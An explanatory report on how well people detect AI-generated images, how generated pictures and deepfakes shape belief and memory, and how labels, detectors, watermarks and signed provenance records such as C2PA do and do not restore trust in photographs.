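Before the viewer looks, a picture has a 10 per cent chance of being generated. If the viewer judges it fake, that chance rises to only 11.5 per cent, and if the viewer judges it real, it falls to about 8.6 per cent. Overall, this viewer is right about 540 of the 1,000 pictures, while someone who called every picture real would be right about 900.

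The assumption of 46 per cent is close to what the survey company Conjointly measured. In early September 2025 it showed 301 US adults six real images and six from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Conjointly's *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?* reports that participants were right about 52 per cent of the generated images and 49 per cent of the real ones, so they called 51 per cent of the real ones fake. The table applies the same 10 per cent share to the results of several experiments.

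| Experiment | Generated items called fake | Real items called fake | Chance that a flagged item is generated, if 10% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern, from Kellogg Insight | 76% | 26% | 25% |
| Tan and colleagues, all six generators | 65% | 36% | 17% |
| Tan and colleagues, Gemini-3-Pro-Image only | 49% | 36% | 13% |
| *As Good as a Coin Toss*, all media | 39% | 35% | 11% |
| Conjointly | 52% | 51% | 10% |

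Even in the Northwestern experiment, where people did best, three in four of the images flagged as generated would be real. A viewer who catches 54 per cent of generated images would have to flag fewer than 6 per cent of real ones for most flags to be correct. Participants in all these experiments flagged at least four times that percentage. The imaginary investigator in the calculation about bribery footage, by contrast, rejected nine fakes in ten and no genuine clips.

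People would probably say "fake" less often if they knew that fakes were rare. A viewer who was half as suspicious would flag 27 per cent of generated images and 23 per cent of real ones. A flagged picture would still have an 11.5 per cent chance of being generated, but the viewer would wrongly reject 207 real pictures instead of 414. So when people can barely tell the two kinds apart, extra suspicion makes them reject more genuine pictures without making a verdict of "fake" more reliable.

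The result depends heavily on the share of generated images. If half the pictures are generated, the same viewer's flags are right 54 per cent of the time. The share may well be that high or higher for an anonymous account that posts dramatic pictures of an event nobody else has reported, but then the viewer's best reason for doubt is the account, and looking harder at the picture adds little.

People are somewhat more likely to be right when they are more confident. Tan's participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and their accuracy rose from about 30 per cent at level 2 to 82 per cent at level 7. But their average rating was 5.18, which the researchers converted to an expected accuracy of about 85 per cent, and they were right only 65 per cent of the time.

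Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content* reports that 57 per cent of 1,509 US adults surveyed in summer 2025 said they were at least somewhat confident that they could tell whether content came from AI. Shen points out that people often describe their own media skills inaccurately. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, people who said they knew a lot about synthetic media did no better than those who had never heard of it.

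### Real photographs under suspicion

Tan's participants rejected 35.8 per cent of genuine photographs overall, and at least 27 per cent in every category. They did worst with receipts and lists, calling 51.3 per cent of the genuine ones fake. Perhaps people have learned to look for garbled text, and a crumpled or badly printed receipt can look garbled too. A refund clerk who judged as they did would turn away about half of the honest customers who sent in a receipt. The participants also caught 71 per cent of the generated receipts, a higher share than in most other categories. They were more trusting of photographs of damaged electronics, rejecting 31 per cent of the real ones but missing 43 per cent of the fakes. Real photographs with odd lighting were among the hardest pictures in Microsoft's quiz, according to PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025).

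These rates probably exaggerate everyday suspicion, because participants in a quiz know that some of the pictures are generated and have been asked to find them. Most of the radiologists who examined X-rays before learning the purpose of their study did not notice that some were artificial.

Pipeline Mag's *AI Images Only Lose Trust Once Someone Suspects They're Fake* (2026), an article written by AI, describes a study by Nielsen Norman Group, a company that studies how people use websites. Without mentioning AI, the researcher Rachel Banawa showed 77 US adults six versions of a home page for an invented consulting firm, three with stock photographs and three with pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.0. They saw each page for ten seconds and then rated how trustworthy and professional it seemed. The two kinds of page scored about the same, but people who suspected that a picture was generated rated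 the site lower, even when they were wrong. One participant complained that a real photograph looked "fake/AI generated".

This shows that people can suspect real photographs of being AI-generated without being prompted, but not how often they do. The company did not report how many people suspected AI or test whether the drop in ratings could be due to chance, and the vast majority did not see whether AI had made a picture as a main concern. Dislike of a website could also cause the suspicion, since someone who already dislikes a site may look for faults in its pictures.

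People can also doubt an image without rejecting it. Farooq and de Vreese (2026), in *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, asked 292 people in the UK to judge generated images. The more realistic an image was, the more often they called it authentic, but the less confident they were in that answer. If people respond to real photographs in the same way, they may accept a photograph as authentic but be unwilling to rely on it for anything important.

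None of these experiments shows whether people doubt real photographs more than they used to. Participants called 26 per cent of real pictures fake in the Northwestern experiment, 51 per cent in Conjointly's and 36 per cent in Tan's, but the pictures and instructions differed too much for these figures to show a trend. The researchers also did not test whether fakes reduce trust in the news, which would mean showing fakes to some people and then comparing their trust in genuine news photographs with that of people who had not seen any. The survey experiments on the liar's dividend come closest to such a test, and in them false claims of fakery generally left trust in the media unchanged.

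There are still good reasons to expect more doubt. As generated images get closer to photographs, a viewer who flags half of them will also flag nearly half of the photographs. Li suggests that people will then rely on what they already believe, accepting fabricated scientific images that suit them and dismissing genuine ones that don't. For example, Li says some may doubt a genuine photograph of the Earth from the Artemis II mission in April 2026. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but politicians have already dismissed real photographs as generated. Kamali and colleagues mention one who wrongly said that a photograph of his opponent was AI-generated.

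Shen is more concerned about the effort. She told Russell that people used to save themselves the work of questioning every picture by believing what they saw, but now "we have to make skepticism our default". She compares the problem to pollution, because platforms spread the fakes while each user has to check them. Russell does not report any measurement of this effort, but Tan's data give a rough idea of it. In the middle fifth of judgements by speed, participants typically took 42 seconds and were right 64 per cent of the time. At that speed and accuracy, someone checking 100 pictures a day would spend about 70 minutes and misjudge around 36 of them. Tan's slowest judgements took about two minutes each and were less accurate than the fastest, but that does not mean that looking longer makes people worse, since participants chose their own pace and probably spent longest on the hardest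 pictures.

Training people to spot generated images can make them less suspicious of real ones. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 intelligence analysts a 30-minute course on generated images. The analysts' accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, mainly because the share of real photographs they recognised as real rose by 14.2 points.

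## How do generated images change what people believe and remember?

The course taught the analysts to sort real pictures from generated ones, but outside a laboratory people rarely do this. They take in what a picture shows and move on. Researchers have therefore also measured what viewers believe and remember afterwards, including viewers who knew that a picture was fake.

### Believing in events that never happened

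A false picture usually accompanies a false claim, and people may believe the claim even without the picture. To measure the picture's effect, researchers have to show some participants the same claim as text only.

*Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviews 22 studies of how deepfakes affect people's beliefs, memories or behaviour, found by searching five databases in April 2024. Only six compared deepfakes with other forms of misinformation such as text, with conflicting results. In two, participants rated the false message as more credible and vivid as a deepfake. In another two, they found the deepfake no more credible than the text. The last two measured false memories, and deepfakes produced about as many as text did.

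Ching and colleagues conclude that speculation about deepfakes goes far beyond the evidence. That seems right, but their review is weak evidence that deepfakes are harmless. Several of the studies used ready-made fakes from YouTube or an art installation, and only four of the 20 experimental studies tested the quality of their fake by checking how credible it looked. The search for studies also ended before the generators of 2025 and 2026 appeared. Even if clumsy fakes mislead people no more than text does, good ones might.

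Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025), in *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, tested homemade deepfakes of invented political scandals on 443 people. Some participants came to remember the scandals, and in some cases their stated intention to vote for the politician fell by up to 20 per cent. But the deepfakes were not consistently more effective than simple text. The Journal, an Irish news site, reported similar results from an experiment with deepfakes of the politicians Simon Harris, Micheál Martin and Mary Lou McDonald making damaging remarks about housing. After watching the videos, people falsely remembered the stories about 23 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent after reading them. Their intention to vote for the politician fell by 4 per cent after the video and 13 per cent after the text.

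These results count against the view that people give recordings special weight, because a false video should then be more convincing than a false sentence. But people who read a news story in an experiment have little reason to doubt it, so video can do little to make it more believable. Video may be more convincing than text once somebody contradicts the story. In Schiff and colleagues' experiments, a politician's false denial worked better against a transcript than against a real clip, and a convincing fake video might also withstand a denial better than a written lie would. An experiment that compares video with text but includes no denial could not detect this.

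Outside the laboratory, a generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread through verified social media accounts in May 2023 and briefly moved financial markets, according to *What you see is not what you get anymore*. Market prices are a useful sign of belief because traders lose money when they are wrong and are not trying to please a researcher. But the posts also described the explosion in words, and the accounts' verified status may have made the posts more convincing, so it is unclear how much the picture contributed.

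According to Wu and colleagues, Reuters in 2026 debunked generated group portraits that linked Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and other public figures to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Such pictures are harder to refute than the Pentagon one, because anyone near the Pentagon could see that it was undamaged, while nobody can inspect a meeting that never took place. Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro accepts up to 14 reference pictures and can keep five people looking the same across images. Someone could therefore make many pictures of the same false meeting, which would agree with one another only because they came from the same references.

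### Remembering what the edited picture showed

People can also misremember events they saw themselves. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus first established the misinformation effect, in which misleading information that people encounter after an event alters their memory of it.

In the best-known experiment with a doctored photograph, from 2002, researchers showed 20 people a fake picture of a childhood ride in a hot-air balloon, interviewed them three times and had them practise imagining the ride. Half of them came to remember it, at least in part. The picture accounted for less than a third of the false memories, according to Fstoppers' *How a Doctored Photo Created False Memories* (2026). Ching and colleagues point out that the experiment had no group that received the story only in words. Other researchers compared photographs with written stories and found that photographs were no better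 at planting false memories. They suggested that people process a written story more deeply.

In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), including Loftus, tested how pictures edited with AI affect memory. The 200 participants, all US residents, looked through 24 pictures for two minutes, including a wedding and a portrait of an astronaut, and then played Pac-Man for two minutes. Next, they saw a second set, which the researchers had described to them as "filtered" versions of the first.

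One group of about 50 saw the originals again. Another saw a set in which AI had altered 12 of the 24 pictures, for instance by adding a military vehicle, removing signs of melting ice or changing a woman's expression. The other two groups saw five-second AI videos made from either the originals or the edited set. Everyone then answered questions about the original pictures, with the important detail masked, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7. The table covers the 12 pictures that the researchers chose to edit.

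| What the group saw second | False answers about the originals | Average confidence in false answers |
|---|---|---|
| The originals again | 18.9% | 4.5 |
| Videos made from the originals | 23.7% | 4.4 |
| AI-edited pictures | 31.4% | 5.0 |
| Videos made from AI-edited pictures | 38.7% | 5.4 |

People who saw edited pictures gave about 1.5 more false answers out of 12 than the control group, which saw the originals again. People who saw videos of edited pictures gave about 2.4 more. The groups did not differ significantly on the 12 unedited pictures, so the edits seem to have damaged memory of the edited pictures rather than memory in general. People who saw the videos were also significantly more confident in their false answers than the control group. Confidence rose less after edited still pictures, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues do not report that rise as significant.

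The experiment returned to the news in October 2026, when Pattie Maes, one of the researchers, discussed it with the Washington Post. *AI-Generated Content Can Plant Fake Memories, Researchers Say* (Yildirim, 2026) repeated the finding that people who saw altered images were overconfident in their false memories, though the evidence for this is firm only for videos. The 24 pictures and 200 participants mentioned in Chinese coverage, IT之家's *研究发现：AI可篡改人类记忆，植入从未发生的虚假事件* (2026), match the 2024 experiment, so the headlines were not about a new result.

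The experiment probably overstates the harm the edits did. The control group saw all the originals twice, while people who saw edited pictures saw the originals of those 12 only once, which may explain part of the gap. The researchers also counted every wrong answer as a false memory, including wrong guesses. Recalling the military vehicle but forgetting which set it was in is a milder mistake than remembering a balloon ride that never happened.

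In ordinary life, though, a person may never see the original again. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe a phone filter that automatically removes bystanders from a photograph and keeps no copy of the original. If the place turns out to be a crime scene, the photographer may use the picture to refresh their memory and then sincerely tell the police that nobody else was there.

Words alone can also badly distort memory. In an experiment from the 1990s that used no doctored photographs, a quarter of participants came to falsely remember getting lost in a shopping mall as children, and 35 per cent did in a larger replication. Misleading AI-written summaries of a video cut eyewitness accuracy from 84 to 45 per cent, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). That drop is larger than any in the table, but the tests were too different to compare directly.

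In 2023 researchers at University College Cork showed nearly 440 people deepfaked clips from film remakes that do not exist, such as *The Matrix* with Will Smith. Close to half claimed to remember the remakes, according to Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories*. Some participants read descriptions of the remakes, which Ching and colleagues report were as effective as the clips at creating false memories.

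### What a financial manager looks like

A generated image can mislead people without showing a false event, because viewers also learn from pictures what things and people are typical. Glickman and Sharot, in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, used Stable Diffusion to generate headshots of a financial manager, and 85 per cent of the results showed White men. In the US, men of all races hold 44.3 per cent of such jobs.

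Glickman and Sharot then ran an experiment with 100 people. In each of 100 rounds, participants saw photographs of six people, one man and one woman of each of three races (White, Asian and Black), and picked the one they thought most likely to be a financial manager. One group then looked at the generated images of managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, about as long as people look at a picture on a phone, while the other group looked at abstract patterns. Both groups then repeated the task.

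Participants who had seen the generated managers chose the White man 38.2 per cent of the time, up from 32.4 per cent. In the other group, the figure went from 28.4 to 27.3 per cent. The gap between these changes was 0.46 standard deviations, a medium effect by the usual standards in psychology. The largest loss was for Asian women, whose share fell from 20.2 to 17.1 per cent. Participants had moved about a ninth of the way from their own starting point to the generator's 85 per cent:

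$$\frac{38.2 - 32.4}{85 - 32.4} \approx 0.11$$

Glickman and Sharot had told these participants that AI had made the pictures, so the shift did not depend on anyone mistaking them for photographs. Learning from the pictures would even have been reasonable if they had been a fair sample of financial managers, but they showed groups of people in the wrong proportions. A fact-checker who examined them one at a time would have found no error, because each showed a plausible manager.

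Glickman and Sharot acknowledge that the experiment does not show how long the shift lasts. Some participants may also have guessed that their choices were supposed to follow the pictures.

Another of their experiments, which did not involve generated images, suggests that people are poor judges of how much an algorithm influences them. Participants estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right, with help from either a biased or an accurate algorithm. The biased one distorted their estimates as much as the accurate one improved them, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. If the same is true of pictures, people could pick up a stereotype from generated images without noticing. A generator that showed occupations in realistic proportions might also correct a stereotype.

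Search engines can show an unrepresentative collection of pictures to far more people. In 2024, Google image searches for "baby peacock" returned many generated pictures of fluffy white chicks with miniature versions of the adult's tail. Real peacock chicks are mostly brown and have no such tail. In 2023, Google's first image result for "tank man", the protester who stood in front of a column of tanks in Beijing in 1989, was a generated selfie of him. Many people know the real photograph and would have recognised the selfie as a fake, but people often search for a baby peacock because they do not know what one looks like.

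Picture libraries have a similar problem. In 2023 Adobe's stock library was selling generated pictures of the war in Gaza, and some websites published one without saying it was generated. Such pictures can also influence later generators, which are trained on existing pictures. A generator trained on enough pictures of the white chicks would produce more of them.

### Fakes that viewers know are fake

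A fake video is no evidence that the event it shows happened, so viewers who know it is fake should ignore it. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether people do this in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, participants watched what looked like a secret recording of John Carter, an invented local official, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. A control group watched the same scene with slot machine noise covering the incriminating words. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

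In the first experiment, people who had read a warning that the video was a deepfake still gave an average rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group, a large difference of 0.96 standard deviations. The second experiment varied the warning and included a real video with the same script. Its control group gave an average rating of −0.29.

| Warning before the video | Fake video | Real video |
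|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General: deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific: this video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The specific warning removed a little over 60 per cent of the fake video's effect, measured against the control group's average. Both warnings also reduced belief in the real confession, even though the general warning did not make people significantly more likely to call the video a deepfake.

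The third experiment used a newer fake video, made by AI software trained on three minutes of footage of an actor. It showed an invented vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Among viewers given a specific warning, 56 per cent believed she was guilty because of the video, compared with 87.5 per cent of those given no warning.

Clark and Lewandowsky focus mainly on the participants who believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who read the warning said they thought the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 still relied on its content to conclude that Carter was guilty.

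But this group included people who answered only "maybe" or "probably", and for them some remaining suspicion is reasonable. Suppose a viewer sees a 25 per cent chance that the warning is wrong and the confession is real, and would otherwise give Carter a 20 per cent chance of being guilty. The viewer should then put the chance of guilt at

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.2 = 0.40$$

which is twice as high as without the video. Participants do seem to have treated the warning as one clue among others. Of the 52, 62 per cent explained their judgement by something they saw in the video, and only 42 per cent mentioned the warning.

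Another difficulty is that Carter is an invented character. Clark and Lewandowsky defend the design by noting that people judge film characters guilty of their on-screen crimes although the film is fiction. But by the same reasoning, some participants may have answered as they did because they took the confession as part of the story. Clark and Lewandowsky concede that they cannot rule this out, though no participant's written answers suggested confusion.

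Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. Participants read about an invented hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. A warning about the deepfake reduced belief in his guilt. It accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in answers in the first experiment and 6 per cent in the second, measured as partial eta squared, which sets aside variation due to the other factors. In both experiments, people who read the warning still thought him guiltier than people who never saw the video.

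In the second experiment, a voiceover also introduced the witness as either a respected doctor or a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Discrediting her reduced belief in the accusation, but even combined with the warning, it only roughly halved the video's effect.

Spearing and colleagues explain this with the continued influence effect, the tendency of false information to affect people's reasoning after it has been corrected. People who discard the accusation no longer know who drove the car in the accident. They may find that gap uncomfortable and fill it with the only name they have. This implies that a correction would work better if it named the real driver, but the experiments did not test this.

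People also sometimes share a picture when they no longer care whether it is real. After Hurricane Helene struck the south-eastern United States in 2024, a generated picture of a crying girl in a boat with a puppy spread widely. When a Republican Party official who had posted it learned that it was probably not real, she replied that she did not know where it had come from and that it did not matter, because it stood for what people were going through. Many people were suffering, and the picture was harmless as an illustration. But others who saw it could not know that she meant it that way, and they could have taken it for a photograph of a real child who needed help.

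### How much the audience contributes

Sceptics can draw on much of this evidence. If text persuades people about as well as video, the false claim matters more than the tool that generated the video. And if people mostly believe what suits them, making fakes easier to produce will change few minds, because people who want to believe something false can already find a reason. In the studies that Ching and colleagues reviewed, participants found deepfakes more credible when the message matched their politics, and this was equally true of text. People who hated a party were also more likely to share deepfakes that made it look bad.

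The review also cites an experiment with fabricated news stories about Ireland's referendum on abortion. Almost half of the voters in the experiment reported a false memory of at least one invented event. Voters on each side were more likely to remember an invented scandal about the opposing campaign.

Prior belief explains who is easiest to mislead, but it does not explain the main results on memory and warnings. Pataranutaporn et al. and Clark and Lewandowsky randomly assigned participants to groups, so the groups should have started with similar beliefs on average, and later differences should be due to what they saw. Few people probably had strong views beforehand about a stranger's expression in a photograph.

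Fraud also suggests that fakes work together with people's expectations. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a case from Hong Kong in early 2024 in which criminals contacted an employee under a false pretext, then held a video meeting with faked versions of senior colleagues. The employee then transferred large sums. The employee presumably expected to take instructions from those colleagues, but the criminals still thought it worth faking their faces and voices.

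Random assignment does not stop participants from guessing what a researcher wants and answering accordingly. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of this in the participants' written explanations. They add that people who called the video fake were still influenced by it, but this is weaker evidence against such guessing, because a participant who was playing along could have called the video fake and still answered as if influenced by it.

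Memory tests have a similar weakness. Someone who gives a false answer may have an altered memory, or may trust the later picture more than their own recollection. Either would produce the same answers in Pataranutaporn and colleagues' experiment.

The evidence is thinnest on how long these effects last. None of the 22 studies in the review included a longer follow-up. The effects might fade within days, or they might grow through what psychologists call the sleeper effect, in which people can remember a message after forgetting why they discounted it. A month later, someone might remember Carter's confession but not the warning. Murphy and colleagues followed up with 300 people after their experiment on political deepfakes and found no lasting changes in beliefs or memories. But the researchers had debriefed those people, which rarely happens to people who see fakes online.

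## Can labels, detectors and origin records restore trust in pictures?

Murphy and colleagues made the fake videos in their study, so they could tell participants which ones were fake. People looking at pictures online depend on others to tell them which are fake. The maker of a picture can label it, software can look for traces of an image generator, a camera can sign its files, and journalists can investigate. Each method supports a different conclusion about the picture.

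### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act makes labelling a legal duty. Under the amended text, published in the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers (the companies that offer a generator) must mark its output in a form that software can read. Deployers (the companies and professionals who use it) must disclose that a deepfake is artificial, at the latest when a viewer first sees it. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, both duties took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. An amendment delayed only the marking duty, and only for systems already on the market, until 2 December, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

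The Act uses "deepfake" more broadly than this report does, to cover objects, places and events as well as people. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) extend the term to realistic things that never existed but plausibly could have. An advertiser who passed off the generated woman with the red umbrella as a photograph would therefore probably need to label the picture, while a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not need a label. Viewers must also be able to notice the label without special tools, so a deployer can't rely on the hidden mark that the provider added.

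The non-binding guidelines leave large gaps. A private person who makes a deepfake and posts it on social media does not have to label it. Nor do platforms that only pass on other people's pictures, though the Commission encourages them to preserve existing labels. A group that releases only an open-source model, not a complete system, does not have to add marks. The guidelines also mention removing a passer-by as an edit that may be too minor to need a label, though this can destroy evidence, as with the phone filter that deletes bystanders.

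The law therefore mainly binds businesses, which have reputations and money to lose. China's rules go further. Since September 2025 they have required both visible labels and hidden data on all AI-generated content, with penalties for removing labels (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, *Implied Authenticity Effect?*).

### Do labels make unlabelled pictures seem real?

A label reading "AI-generated" gives viewers a reason to doubt that the scene happened. But if they come to expect labels on every generated image, they may take a missing label as a sign that a picture is genuine.

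Pawelczyk and colleagues tested both effects in April 2025 on 877 German Instagram users. Each participant saw twelve posts, six with real news photographs and six with images generated or altered with AI, and rated whether each event had taken place. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images carried a label, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other.

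On a scale from 0 to 1, either label lowered the rating of the image that carried it by about 0.09 (0.27 standard deviations). Seeing labels also raised the ratings of unlabelled pictures by 0.019. The increase was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for AI images, and only the increase for real photographs was statistically significant. Labels may therefore help people believe genuine photographs, but the experiment was too small to show that the two increases differ.

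These figures allow a rough estimate of how many fakes need labels. If a share *s* of them carry one, and the others gain the full 0.019, the two effects cancel when

$$0.092\,s = 0.019\,(1-s), \qquad s \approx 0.17$$

So labels would lower average belief in fakes if they covered more than about one in six of them. But the spillover might grow as people get used to the law and start to take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real.

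In a 2026 study in *Frontiers in Computer Science*, 276 people saw a shop page for a power bank or a perfume, with the product picture labelled "AI-generated", labelled "human-generated" or left unlabelled, according to Pipeline Mag. The AI label lowered the power bank page's perceived authenticity by about half a point, which was barely significant (*p* = 0.049), and the drop was not significant for both products combined. People who saw the AI label were also somewhat more willing to buy. The "human-generated" label had no effect, perhaps because most viewers already assumed that a photographer had taken the picture. Viewers also have little reason to trust that label, since anyone can put it on a fake.

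Even an accurate label that identifies a picture's origin doesn't establish whether what it shows is true. A news agency could label an accurate reconstruction of an accident as AI-generated, while a misleading photograph beside it would need no label. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* describes this problem in text, where AI labels lowered trust in true posts and raised it in false ones.

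### Warning people that a fake is coming

A platform that doesn't know which pictures are fake can still warn people that some are. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, tested this with 1,093 people in the UK and a well-made deepfake of the actor Tom Cruise. One group watched five genuine clips, and a second watched four of those clips and the deepfake. When asked whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary, 34.1 per cent of the first group said yes, compared with 32.9 per cent of the second.

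A third group saw the same clips as the second but learned beforehand that at least one was a deepfake. Only 21.6 per cent picked out the deepfake and nothing else. That is close to the 20 per cent expected from picking one of the five videos at random, but it counts the nearly half who chose more than one video as wrong. Of those who chose a single video, about four in ten were right, twice the rate for guessing. The warning still led many people to reject genuine clips, as general warnings did in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments.

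Lewis and colleagues conclude that a warning can't rely on viewers to find the fake themselves. It has to identify the fake, and viewers have to trust whoever identified it. In a political dispute, viewers may dismiss the warning as biased.

### Automatic detectors

Detectors are meant to identify generated pictures without relying on a viewer's eyesight or politics. Developers usually train a detector on real and generated pictures until it can distinguish them statistically. A positive result means that a picture resembles the generated examples, but doesn't prove that a generator made it.

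*SYNCRED-BENCH* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 600 images containing false claims, all generated with OpenAI's GPT Image 2. The images included official notices, receipts, certificates, news pages and chat screenshots. The team gave many of them scanner shadows, fax noise or the glare of a photographed screen to imitate ordinary handling. It also collected 450 real images of the same kinds to measure false alarms.

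The systems tested included dedicated detectors and 15 general language models that can read images. The table gives a selection. Its last column is based on the same assumption as the earlier comparison of human judges, that 10 per cent of the pictures are generated.

| Judge | Generated images flagged | Real images flagged | Chance that a flagged image is generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive AI, a commercial detector | 75% | 1% | 90% |
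| Claude Opus 4.6, a language model | 70% | 4% | 66% |
| Sightengine, a commercial detector | 55% | 6% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4, a language model | 12% | 2% | 35% |
| Majority vote of human annotators | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| AI-vs-Real, an open-source detector | 79% | 69% | 11% |

The best detector is far more useful than a person, mainly because it rarely flags real pictures. The open-source one catches slightly more fakes but also flags most real documents, so its results are almost meaningless. A newspaper that quoted only "79 per cent accuracy on fakes" would leave out these false alarms.

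If one picture in a thousand were AI-generated, only about 8 per cent of the images Hive flagged would be AI-generated. An insurer could reasonably use Hive to choose which claims to examine, but not to reject claims automatically. Hive also missed a quarter of the fakes, so a receipt it doesn't flag may still be fake.

Most of the language models did much worse. On average they flagged 31 per cent of the generated images, and only 10.5 per cent once Yang and colleagues limited false alarms to 5 per cent of the real images. One model judged a forged notice postponing an exam to be real because its typography, layout and paper texture were consistent, all of which a generator can imitate.

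All the fakes came from one OpenAI generator, because Yang and colleagues found no other that could reliably make such documents at the time. OpenAI has since released a newer version, and a detector may do better or worse on pictures unlike those it was trained on.

In *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can't Trust Our Eyes*, a set of interviews by the Columbia Journalism Review, the verification expert Henk van Ess calls hybrid pictures, which mix real and fake parts, the hardest fakes to spot. Someone might change only the badge on a soldier's uniform in a real photograph of an atrocity. Nearly all of the picture would still come from the real scene, but the badge could lead viewers to blame the wrong army.

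### Signing a file

A provenance record approaches the problem from the other end. Instead of searching a finished picture for signs of fakery, it documents the picture's history from the start. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for such records, called Content Credentials. It works roughly like this:

1. When a camera takes a photograph or a generator makes an image, the software calculates a hash, a short string of characters that acts as a fingerprint of the file. Changing even one pixel produces a different hash.
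2. The software writes a list of statements about the file, such as the device, the time, and whether a camera or a trained model produced it.
3. It signs the statements and the hash with a private key, a secret number held by the device or company. A certificate from a recognised authority links the key to its owner.
4. Anyone who receives the file can use the matching public key to check the signature, and can calculate the hash again. If the hashes differ, somebody has changed the file since the signing.
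5. An editing program that follows the standard adds a new signed record and keeps the old one, so that a viewer can follow the changes.

An invisible watermark such as Google's SynthID is part of the picture itself. The generator makes changes to pixels across the whole picture that are too small for people to notice, and a separate program looks for the pattern. The watermark can survive a screenshot, which creates a new file without the original record, but it carries much less information than a signed history. Finding it is good evidence that a particular company's tool generated or edited the picture. If the program doesn't find it, the picture may still be AI-generated or edited, because another tool may have been used or somebody may have damaged the pattern by reworking the image.

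The two methods can also contradict each other. If someone opens a generated image in an editing program that signs its output, the image can get a valid record that mentions only the editing, while the watermark may still show that a generator made it. Someone who checked only the signature would wrongly conclude that a person made the picture, so checking software should look for both the signature and the watermark.

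Google's Pixel 10 phones, launched in 2025, digitally sign the photographs taken with their camera app. Google said in November 2025 that it had put its SynthID watermark on more than 20 billion pieces of content, which is only about as many pictures as OpenAI's tools now produce in seven weeks. European law now requires generators to mark their images, and the EU's voluntary code asks for several layers of marking, according to Faegre Drinker, but no such rule requires camera companies to sign real photographs.

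Records are also easy to lose. Briefly's *A visual verification tax comes due* points out that social platforms systematically remove contextual information from uploaded pictures. A screenshot drops the record too. Viewers can therefore infer little from a missing record. Suppose that 10 per cent of pictures are generated and none of those carries a camera's signature. If 1 per cent of real photographs reach viewers with their signatures intact, an unsigned picture has a 10.1 per cent chance of being generated, hardly more than the 10 per cent chance for any picture. If 95 per cent of real photographs kept their signatures, the chance would be about 69 per cent.

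Signatures would thus become more informative as more people used them, but people whose phones could not sign would be doubted more than they are today. A bystander with an old phone who filmed a police officer beating someone would be one example. Rini points out that members of marginalised groups often rely on recordings to be believed, so this is a serious objection to treating unsigned pictures as suspect.

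### What a valid signature leaves open

Suppose a phone signs a photograph of the woman with the red umbrella, and a newspaper's software confirms that the signature is valid and that nobody has changed the file. The editors can be fairly confident that this phone's camera app produced the picture at about the recorded time. That rules out a picture generated from a prompt and uploaded directly.

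But even with a valid signature, the photographer could have paid the woman to cross the road or put the wrong city in the caption. If the phone's software sharpened the van's number plate before signing and invented some characters, the signature covers those too. The phone might even have photographed a generated image on a good screen, and the file's recorded history would still be accurate. A thief who obtained a signer's private key could sign anything.

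A signing camera would have certified each photograph Appert took of actors posing for his firing-squad scenes as a real photograph. It would have exposed his composites only if a buyer had asked to see the records. A record of Bendiksen's editing might have revealed the computer-generated people in his book, but only if the festival in Perpignan had routinely checked such records.

### How investigators check footage

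Newsrooms that investigate footage combine several of these methods with older ones. Their first step is to save the original video immediately, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). Copies can mislead even when nobody intends it. Malachy Browne of the *New York Times* told CJR that copying can change a video's frame rate, causing an investigator to miss the moment a missile detonates.

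Investigators then work out where and when someone filmed a clip, and compare it with others of the same event. After federal agents killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, the investigative group Bellingcat synchronised bystanders' videos of Pretti being disarmed and shot. It published findings as it confirmed them, because its founder, Eliot Higgins, expected false statements from the government. GIJN describes a team that tracked a man by his haircut across several videos but held back because it lost sight of him for a few frames between clips. A writer for Poynter (2026), a journalism institute, showed why such care is necessary by using an AI video generator to make a realistic doorbell video of a masked attacker in a few minutes.

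Agreement between clips is strong evidence only if they come from unconnected sources, so investigators also ask who filmed them. In PetaPixel's *Photography’s Truth Is Under Attack and Giving Up Is Not an Option*, the photojournalist Brian Palmer argues that a human photographer, unlike an image generator, was at the scene, can answer questions and has a track record.

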